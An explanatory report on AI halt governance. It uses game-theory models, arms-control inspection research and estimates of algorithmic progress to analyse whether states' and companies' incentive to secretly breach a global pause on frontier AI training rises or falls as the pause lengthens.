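# How the incentive to cheat on a global AI halt changes as the halt lengthens

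## What a global AI halt would forbid and who might cheat

A global AI halt is an international agreement that stops the training of AI models more capable than a set limit. A halt with a planned end is a pause. No such agreement was in force in December 2026. Supporters of a halt fear that developers will build systems beyond human control before anyone knows how to make them safe. A standard objection is that somebody would defect. Defection is any breach of the agreement by a state, company or individual, whether open or secret. It could give the defector a technology that everyone else had agreed to forgo. Designers of a halt need to know whether the incentive to defect grows or fades over time, because inspections strong enough for the first year might be too weak in the fifth. Every estimate of how that incentive would change is a projection, because there is no halt to observe.

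### Training, compute and thresholds

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, which takes weeks or months, a developer repeatedly feeds the model text, code and images, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Post-training, which is usually smaller, then teaches the model to follow instructions or work through problems. Inference is running the finished model for users. Frontier training runs are the largest of their time and use thousands of specialised chips.

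Engineers measure a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, is something else. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to enforce a pause, uses FLOP for the number of calculations in a run and FLOPS for the speed of the hardware. A common rule of thumb for the size of a run is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

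Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Hardware is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which peaks at roughly 10^15 operations per second. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of their peak, about 3,200 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that drafted a model halt agreement in 2025, estimates in its *Summary* of the draft that 16 H100s cost very roughly $500,000. At that price, the 3,200 chips would cost about $100 million, not including buildings and power.

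A compute threshold is the amount of computation, or the size of chip cluster, above which an activity is illegal or subject to monitoring. Governments care about capability, and compute serves as a proxy for it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives the usual reasons: training compute correlates with capability and is easier to quantify than the other inputs to AI development. The European Union's AI Act already sets a threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Developers of such models have extra duties under the Act but may still train them, whereas a halt would forbid the training.

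Proposals disagree widely about how much computation a training run should be allowed to use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. On the assumptions above, reaching the lowest limit in three months would take about 320 chips, and reaching the highest would take about 320,000. MIRI's draft sets the lowest limit. It also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, requires monitoring of any run above 10^22 FLOP, and would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a supervised facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the cluster threshold leaves a wide margin.

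The effect of a fixed compute threshold changes over time. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a threshold that once covered only the leaders soon covers many others. MIRI cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. The median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is 165 by the end of 2028, assuming no halt. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation, so runs below the threshold become more dangerous. Existing rules also depend heavily on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the regimes it examined had an independent technical way to verify reported training compute.

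Most proposals still control chips, because software and training methods are harder to control. Anyone can copy software easily, and people can explain a new training method in conversation. Chips are physical objects with very few makers. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines for doing so. Some analysts doubt that controlling chips is enough. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) contrasts missile silos, which inspectors can see, with training that can go on inside private data centres. It also points to the thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source groups that work on AI outside the leading firms.

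### Governments, companies and smugglers

A government would cheat for strategic advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers in which both gain from mutual restraint, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret. The cheating government wants a breakout, a secret advance that yields a decisive lead before others can respond. Governments also have the best means to cheat, because they can pay for a large site, classify it and turn inspectors away.

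A company's motive to cheat would be profit. Investors valued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, at $965 billion in a funding round in May 2026, which suggests how much a place at the frontier is worth. Fudan University's analysis warns that firms could announce a slowdown but keep developing new versions internally. A company is more exposed than a state because it answers to a national government and its employees can report it, but it is less exposed if that government is complicit. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology firms to deploy their AI on classified networks. According to the Fudan analysis, such arrangements are moving leading AI work into places that outsiders cannot inspect.

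Smugglers could cheat on a halt without training any AI themselves. They would supply undeclared compute, meaning AI chips outside the monitoring system, to the governments and companies that wanted to train. They profit from the black-market premium, the amount by which a good's illegal price exceeds its legal price. US export controls have already created a market for diversion, the redirection of legally sold chips to a forbidden buyer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company named Megaspeed, and that Huang claimed to have been unaware of it.

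### Prize, cost, detection and penalty

Arguments about whether "cheating pays" often run together four quantities that can move in different directions. Take a party considering a covert training run, that is, a forbidden run hidden from inspectors. Let V be the prize for success, already discounted for the risk that the run fails or produces something its builder cannot control. Let C be the cost of the attempt, p the chance of being caught in time, and L the penalty. The expected gain is:

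E = (1 − p) × V − p × L − C

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once p exceeds (V − C) / (V + L). The figures below are invented, in arbitrary units, to illustrate the calculation. They start from a halt in which cheating has an expected net gain of zero.

| | Year 1 | Year 5, if temptation rises | Year 5, if temptation fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize (V) | 100 | 150 | 80 |
| Cost (C) | 10 | 4 | 4 |
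| Chance of being caught in time (p) | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Penalty (L) | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| Expected gain (E) | 0 | +62 | −50 |
| Detection chance needed to deter | 50% | 70% | 42% |

Training gets cheaper in both versions of year five, but this alone increases the incentive to cheat only slightly. A fall in cost from 10 to 4 adds 6 to the expected gain, whereas a ten-point drop in the chance of detection adds 18 in year one. The price of chips does little to deter a rich government when the prize is strategic dominance. Cheaper training raises the risk of cheating indirectly, because more parties can afford an attempt and a run that needs fewer chips leaves less for inspectors to find.

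To deter cheating, inspectors must be able to detect a secret training run within the response window, the period in which others can still discover an advance and respond to it. Finding the run after it has succeeded is too late to deter anyone.

Penalties also depend on who cheats. A company can lose its chips and its executives can go to prison, but no court has authority over a great power, so its main penalty is losing the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of compliance features built into chips, argues that the more an agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe, the more a defector stands to lose. Without an agreement, both sides race and share a risk of catastrophe, and a side caught defecting sends both back to that race because the other side can abandon the agreement at once. The study adds that this deterrent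 may be weaker if the restrictions are built into the chips, because the defector keeps its head start for as long as the honest side needs to disable them on its own hardware.

### Does temptation rise or fade?

Those who expect the temptation to cheat to rise argue that chip factories keep producing and researchers keep finding better methods during a halt, so the gap widens between what the agreement allows and what a determined party could build. Because compliant rivals do not advance, a cheat could also get further ahead before they caught up. Gan's model assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months during the pause. The weaker country, which starts six months behind, would at first need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. Two years into the pause, it would need 5.74 months. The capability gap would be the same, but the other side would have less than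 half as long to notice and react. Gan's inputs are illustrative, not estimates of real national capabilities, but growth in compute alone is enough to shorten the time needed.

Cheating may instead become less attractive as a halt lengthens, partly because safety research can continue while capability research stops. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger of every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. A state that waits can then hope for the same technology at much lower risk, while a cheat gains only by getting it sooner. Inspectors also improve with practice. Laboratories that have disbanded their frontier teams would find it hard to reassemble them quietly, and officials who have spent a career under the rules may come to treat them as normal. States may also give up less by complying than it seems. Semafor's columnist Reed argued in 2026 that existing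 AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped immediately, provided that data-centre capacity expanded. Current rules would allow this, since *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing compute-threshold regime places any obligation on inference.

Both cases have weaknesses. Safety knowledge is hard to keep from a cheat, and a secret run becomes more attractive if published research has made it less likely to end in disaster. Habit can also turn into complacency. Gan's results support the pessimists in one respect, because the measures studied only delay the moment when cooperation stops being worthwhile. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring delays it by about 13 months, and verified safety research by both sides delays it by six to seven months. Inspection would have to keep improving to offset the growth of compute indefinitely.

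Much therefore depends on whether compute keeps growing, as Gan assumes it will. MIRI's draft would require chip factories to be monitored or shut down, and would restrict research into more efficient chips and training methods. Such terms would slow the advances that shrink the response window, but states would have to accept far more intrusion than a limit on training alone requires.

### Politics in December 2026

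Calls for a slowdown have spread from campaigners to parts of the industry and Congress. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for leading laboratories to slow or pause frontier training together, provided that several countries took part and others could verify it. According to Fudan University, the call got a cool reception, and Anthropic itself released new models five days later. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040.

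A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill has sat in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Public opinion may help, since *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Three other bills would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues report that the strongest, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let regulators cap how fast capabilities grow and would give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders, which would begin almost immediately,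 but that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. None of these bills is law, and none could bind another country.

The United States and China have made progress in talks on narrower subjects. The two presidents agreed in Beijing in May to open a government dialogue on AI. After a September summit in Washington, they added a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in November that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards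 that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Nothing in these reports amounts to a limit on training. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University names verification and a lack of strategic trust among the obstacles to deeper talks on military AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

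## Game-theory models of a pause that lasts

To judge whether a pause would survive, governments need to know how short the response window has become, how much inspection would deter a cheat who has that much time, and whether both sides would pay for that inspection. Gan combines the questions about inspection in one game and solves it at successive dates in a 36-month pause. The game's values are illustrative, so the reasons its dates move matter more than the dates themselves.

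### Four payoffs and two limits on monitoring

The players are a leading country and a follower six months behind. At a review date, each chooses whether to keep pausing or to advance. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If one advances in secret and the other does not respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6.

Gan builds these payoffs from simpler values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control of the technology is worth 4, split equally unless one country breaks out. A catastrophe destroys both values, and its probability is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A joint pause therefore gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while a successful breakout gives the country that advances 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. This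 is a prisoner's dilemma because both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but without inspections each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

Inspections give a cheat something to lose. Let m be the monitoring intensity, meaning the expected number of true findings per month if a party is cheating, and let w be the response window in months. Findings arrive at random, so the chance of at least one in time is 1 − e^(−mw). After a timely finding, the honest country restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff. With C, T and R as the payoffs from cooperation, breakout and racing, deterrence requires:

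m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

In the baseline, the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.0319, or one finding every 31 months on average. This low rate is enough because a cheat stands to gain only 0.7 over cooperation and to lose 1.5, so a 32% chance of being caught in time removes the incentive to cheat.

Consent sets an upper limit. Joining is voluntary, so neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains by pausing instead of racing. If η is what each country pays per unit of monitoring, then:

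m ≤ (C − R) / η

Gan sets η at 27, so the ceiling is 0.0556 findings per month. Even at the start of the pause, the monitoring needed for deterrence lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, more than half of what it gains from cooperating.

The threat to restart must also be credible. In the baseline it is, because the honest country's payoff is 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

### How the agreement runs out of time

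The follower advances through its own research and diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but it closes a fixed 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks. Closing the last part of the gap depends on the follower's own research, which is why a six-month lag takes 12 months to close.

In the model, quadrupling compute doubles the pace of that research, so with compute doubling every six months, the pace doubles every year.

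| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff after paying for it | Do both countries still gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but paying them would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, compared with 1.0 from racing. The least monitoring that deters cheating equals the most that countries would accept when the window is 6.89 months long, at month 18.9. After that, any monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would leave countries worse off than racing.

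Required monitoring slightly more than doubles in the first two years, and Gan's equations imply a steeper rise later. Once catching up takes only a few months, diffusion adds little and the window shrinks in proportion as research capacity grows, halving every year. The monitoring needed then doubles every year.

The planned end of the pause matters too, because a breakout has to succeed before everyone restarts. In a 36-month pause, a secret programme that starts after month 31.8 cannot overtake the leader in time, so the dangerous period lasts 13 months, from month 18.9 to month 31.8. Gan's figures imply that a pause of about 26 months or less would have no dangerous period, because a cheat starting at month 18.9 would have less than the 6.89 months it needed before the restart. In a five-year pause, such as the one in Plan A, the dangerous period would last more than three years, and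 in a halt with no end date it would never end. The 26-month figure is rough, because a cheat might gain something by narrowing the gap before the restart, and Gan's payoffs do not cover that case.

Deterrence is also a weaker standard than prevention. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that tried to break out anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. Holding its chance of success to 10% would take 0.192 findings per month at the start of the pause, which is six times the deterrence level and more than three times the most either country would pay for. Even at the spending ceiling, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time. The agreement therefore deters a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but offers much less protection against one that overrates its chances or values the prize more highly.

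### What brings the date forward or pushes it back

Gan varies the inputs separately, and the last month in which cooperation holds moves a long way.

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Honest country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Honest country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
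| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never holds |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 22.8 |
| Leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Each month the honest country needs to restart brings the date forward by about four months. Gan assumes that this restart time stays constant during the pause, but it could well grow. Losing frontier teams would hamper a cheat, but it would also slow an honest laboratory's restart and so weaken the threat that is supposed to deter cheating.

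An agreement between near equals is much harder to sustain. A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes, so it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it therefore takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost the countries could not reach an agreement, but at half that cost they could at least begin one. If the rivals are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. Whether cooperation holds then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, it never holds.

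*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Two states choose once between racing to superintelligence, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make development as safe as possible. A race can be the only stable outcome when the two are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide who wins. Neither state has to hide anything or respond over time, so the result does not depend on Gan's response window.

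Unequal stakes can also shorten an agreement. If the leader would win 60% of control in an open race, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from a breakout. Cooperation then lasts only until month 2.9, compared with month 25.7 if the leader's share were 45%. A follower with poor prospects in a race is most tempted to cheat, so giving it a larger share of the benefits might extend the pause.

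### Safety research can lower or raise temptation

Safety research is the best reason to expect the temptation to cheat to fade. Gan studies an agreement under which both countries do the same amount of safety research, with verification. In the simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by 32% over a 36-month pause. Applied to the game, the same cut lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the cooperative payoff to 2.6. Each country then gains less by breaking out, and both will pay more for monitoring. A window of 5.44 months is then enough, which moves the last date from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The gain disappears if verifying the safety research adds more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

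Gan lowers the risk only when both countries cooperate, although a country that cheated would probably benefit from the research too. Gan does not run the case where the same 32% cut also applies to the risks of a breakout and a race, but putting those lower risks into the formulas gives payoffs of about 2.6 for cooperation, 3.5 for breakout and 1.4 for racing. Cooperation would then need a window of 12.6 months, longer than the 12 available on the first day. Safety knowledge that helped everyone equally would therefore make the pause harder to sustain, even though it would make the world safer.

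Fear of a lone breakout has the opposite effect. Gan assumes that a breakout carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If that risk exceeded 34%, a breakout would no longer be tempting under Gan's payoffs, and deterrence would need no monitoring. Roussel and colleagues call the corresponding region of their model "Trust", because both states prefer a joint pause and the remaining danger is that each expects the other to race. A halt might begin in that region, when governments are most afraid of the technology, and leave it as research makes a secret run look survivable. A long period without accidents could also make a secret run look survivable, even if the actual danger had not changed.

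When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those of the underlying scenario, the agreement can no longer hold from the start of the pause. A race that begins then carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join it. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the beginning. But cooperation is worth less because a race is less dangerous, and at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

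Each additional year of a pause also reduces risk by less. In Gan's simulations, the global risk of catastrophe falls from 80% in a race to 27% with a 12-month joint pause, 7% with 24 months, 2.3% with 36 and 1.5% with 48. The fourth year removes less than one percentage point, while the monitoring needed keeps rising. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes development. If the other country continues, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% risk.

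A limit that rises with safety could relieve some of this pressure. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose AI becomes dangerous only when it advances past a safe level, which rises steadily. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the safe level rises. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by staying within that level. Under a halt with a fixed ceiling, the benefits that states forgo could instead accumulate as their safety knowledge improves.

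### If chips stop multiplying or the prize grows

Gan assumes that compute keeps growing, which makes an agreement look fragile. Gan also assumes that the prize stays the same, which may make the agreement look sturdier than it would be.

In Gan's equations, a secret programme's start date matters only because research capacity grows over time. If that growth stops, a programme that starts in month 30 takes as long to catch up as one that starts in month 1. The window stays at 12 months or slightly more, required monitoring never exceeds 0.0319, and the agreement remains viable as long as the other values don't change. A treaty that froze both countries' research capacity would therefore make the start date irrelevant. Freezing the chip stock alone might not be enough, because training methods could still improve.

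The breakout payoff could grow because the economy or the armed forces come to depend more on AI, or because the stock of chips that a new model could use has multiplied. Gan does not vary this payoff by itself, but the formula shows that the result is sensitive to it. If the payoff, T, rises from 3.2 to 4.0 and everything else stays the same, deterrence requires ln(3.0 / 1.5) / 12 = 0.0578 findings per month, but the parties will pay for only 0.0556. A breakout payoff of about 3.92 is enough to prevent an agreement on the first day.

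The effect is milder if the technology becomes more valuable to everyone. T also reaches 4.0 if strategic control is worth 5 instead of 4, but the payoffs from cooperating and racing also rise. The same calculation then gives a critical window of about 8.1 months, and cooperation lasts until roughly month 14. A growing prize undermines cooperation most when a state can capture it only by breaking out in secret. Letting compliant states use existing AI widely and share the income from it might keep the cooperative payoff rising too.

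Gan may also overstate what a follower would gain by cheating successfully. In the game, a follower has broken out once it passes the frozen frontier. But in the calibration, the follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The follower therefore has little reason to cheat unless a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack or military coercion.

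### Inspection games and the price of openness

Arms-control research studied the need to catch a cheat before a deadline before AI policy did. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes models in which an inspector checks whether a party is keeping an obligation it may have an interest in breaking. The aim is to find a scheme that makes compliance the better choice, even for a party that plans its violation around the inspections. *Timely inspection and deterrence* added a "critical time", the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to serve its purpose. Gan's response window is the same kind of limit, except that it shrinks over time.

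Regular inspections become less effective as the time needed to complete a secret programme shrinks. Suppose that a perfect inspection takes place every 12 months. At the start of Gan's pause, it would catch any secret programme just in time. By month 24, a cheat could begin the day after an inspection and finish in 5.74 months, about six months before the next one. Random inspection dates remove that safe interval. Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, distinguish schemes with a fixed number of random inspections from schemes that fix only the expected number. The weakness of a fixed number is that, after the last inspection of the year, a party knows that no more are coming that year.

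Success can also undermine an inspectorate. If an inspector is certain that everyone complies, inspections look like wasted money, but if it stops inspecting, the incentive to cheat returns. *Inspection Games*, a survey of the field, describes a remedy called leadership, in which the inspector commits to a strategy in advance and announces it. For a long halt, this would mean guaranteeing the inspection budget years in advance, so that governments could not cut it after several years in which inspectors found no violations.

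Money may not be the main constraint, however. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat the budget for inspections as negligible compared with the costs of arming and war. In their model, the problem with monitoring is that what inspectors learn can also help their own state attack or outcompete the one they are inspecting. An agreement works only if some level of openness lets inspectors detect cheating without giving their state too great an advantage. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

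Iraq's dispute with weapons inspectors in the 1990s shows the conflict at its most severe. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but proving it would have required inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security, at a time when the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the inspectors largely to protect the regime, and that the United States took this as evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could watch being built over several years. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production.

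A large AI data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, but civilian and military work inside it can look the same, and the building may hold commercial and state secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to restrain a rival's military use of a technology without giving up the technology's civilian uses.

Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests a second reason a halt might have a time limit. The faster a state can arm in secret, the more closely others must watch it. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors need access to more buildings, more often and at shorter notice, until one side considers the exposure too dangerous. Their model does not predict when this would happen, and Gan's leaves out the security risk of inspections. If states value secrecy much more than money, Gan's consent limit should be based on that risk rather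 than on financial cost.

Better technology can reduce exposure, though. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the first US–Soviet strategic arms limits possible. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, neither superpower could accept anytime, anywhere inspections. They settled on narrower access, including a sensor at a factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. A comparable device for AI would confirm that chips were not training a forbidden model, but would not reveal what else they were doing. Faster verification would also help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that if verification were close to real time, a cheat might have only hours to complete a decisive action.

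### Whether a long future supports cooperation

Long agreements look more hopeful in repeated games. Players who expect to meet again can punish a cheat later, and by the folk theorem this can sustain cooperation under certain conditions. Suppose the two countries played Gan's game once a year, with no inspectors but with cheating visible afterwards, and one act of cheating ended cooperation for good. Each country would weigh a single gain of 0.7 against a loss of 1.5 in every later year. Cooperation is the better choice if next year counts for at least 32% as much as this year. The detection chance required in Gan's game is also 32%, because the gain and the loss are the same.

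A successful breakout might leave no later chance to punish the cheater. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the conditions for sustaining cooperation through repetition fail in AI development. They fail most clearly if one secret advance can settle the contest. Inspectors then have to punish the cheater before the advance is complete.

Cooperation is easier to sustain if cheating gives a firm a lead without ending the game. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm threaten to race forever if the other departs from the agreed pace. At moderate danger, this threat sustains permanent pacing as long as pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as a race. If firms can hide their progress for a fixed period, pacing lasts only if that period is short enough, because a cheating firm can use it to build a lead that its rival may never close. But if the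 danger is high enough, pacing lasts however long the period is, and if the danger is too low, pacing fails even when the period is very short.

Their agreement has no expiry date, which helps to isolate the cause of Gan's result. The firms have a fixed top speed, so a secret lead of a given size takes as long to build in the tenth year as in the first. Pacing that is stable at the beginning therefore remains stable. In these models, a longer agreement undermines cooperation only if cheaters can advance faster as time passes.

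Faster monitoring usually helps, but *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), another model by the same economists, contains an exception. In it, firms can stop only once and learn of a rival's decision after a delay. If neither trusts the other to be rational, they race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster monitoring can make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Much faster monitoring restores the incentive to stop at once. This result applies best to the start of a halt, and perhaps to a renewal after a lapse, when each government would like the other to commit first.

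Punishment may become a weaker deterrent over time. Some strategists propose deterring a breakout by threatening to sabotage or bomb a rival's AI projects. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think this approach could slow AI progress but doubt that it could stop progress permanently. Better surveillance could expose saboteurs, and better security could protect projects from cyberattack. States would then have only the threat of missile strikes, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

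Gan's game does not include repeated renewals, and Gan suggests that they could make cooperation easier because governments would have a longer future at stake. Renewals could also make cooperation harder. In the game, the value of cooperating is 2.5 at every review date, as if the pause would run to its planned end. If governments foresee a collapse in month 19, staying in at month 12 is worth less than 2.5, and one of them may leave sooner.

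The political scientist Robert Powell's work on shifting power suggests who might restart first. In Coe and Vaynman's summary of one of his models, the cost of arming and the resulting shift in power can explain why states arm, or go to war to stop a rival from arming. The leader in a long pause faces a less visible shift as its response window shrinks, and it might prefer to restart while it still has time to respond. Gan proposes writing this change into the agreement from the start, through detection standards that tighten over time or an earlier scheduled restart.

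## How the cost of a forbidden training run changes during a halt

Gan's response window shrinks because a secret programme gains computing power over time. Better training methods would also shrink it, even with a fixed stock of chips, because each run would need fewer of them. In an ordinary race, cheaper training does little to help a country that is behind, because the frontier advances too. During a halt, the frontier stays fixed while the cost of reaching it can keep falling. How fast that cost falls depends mainly on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

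### How researchers infer the rate

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They collect the release dates, training compute and test scores of past models, work out how much of the improvement extra compute can explain, and credit the rest to better methods and data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes two ways of doing this. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the required compute fell. The other is to fit an equation to all the models at once.

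Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took the second route. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To separate them, the researchers measured k within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in a family share the same methods and differ mainly in size. They found an average k of 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297 / 0.168)).

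The value of k is uncertain. Estimates range from 1× to 50× a year, with the LLaMA 2 family alone giving 4× and LLaMA 3.1 giving 20×. If the central estimate is right, a halt that limits only compute would still allow much of the progress in capability. Better methods would add about 0.3 units of capability a year at constant compute, compared with the 0.55 a year that the frontier as a whole was gaining.

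Older work suggests a slower rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute requirement halved about every eight months, or fell about 2.8× a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was roughly 5 to 14 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar annual figures: a guess of 4× from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 3× from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The 3× figure is weaker support because it concerns the cost of running models rather than training them. That estimate is based on the falling prices of open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware.

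Epoch AI's survey found estimates of yearly gains in training efficiency that ranged, including error bars, from 1.1× to 300×. Its best guess, counting post-training, is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so a few unusual models can change an estimate substantially. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that gain were repeated every month, efficiency would improve more than 200 million times in a year. Some estimates also assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date, and correcting this might cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Tuning models to the benchmarks can also make progress look faster than it is.

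MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest headline figure. It fits a separate line at each capability level, using only models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, then averages the slopes with subjective weights. Epoch AI reports that the median slope is much lower, at 16× per year. In the LessWrong comments on the paper, the author prefers the median because outliers distort it less, and accepts that leaving out proprietary models with unknown compute is a weakness.

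Still, a follower in a halt would first try to catch up. Part of the speed of catching up comes from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the original training compute. Distillation works only up to the teacher's level, so a cheat could use it to approach the frozen frontier cheaply, but getting past the frontier would cost much more.

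### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same factor on a small run as on a large one, but with some methods the saving depends on the size of the run. In an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a new method saves a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP.

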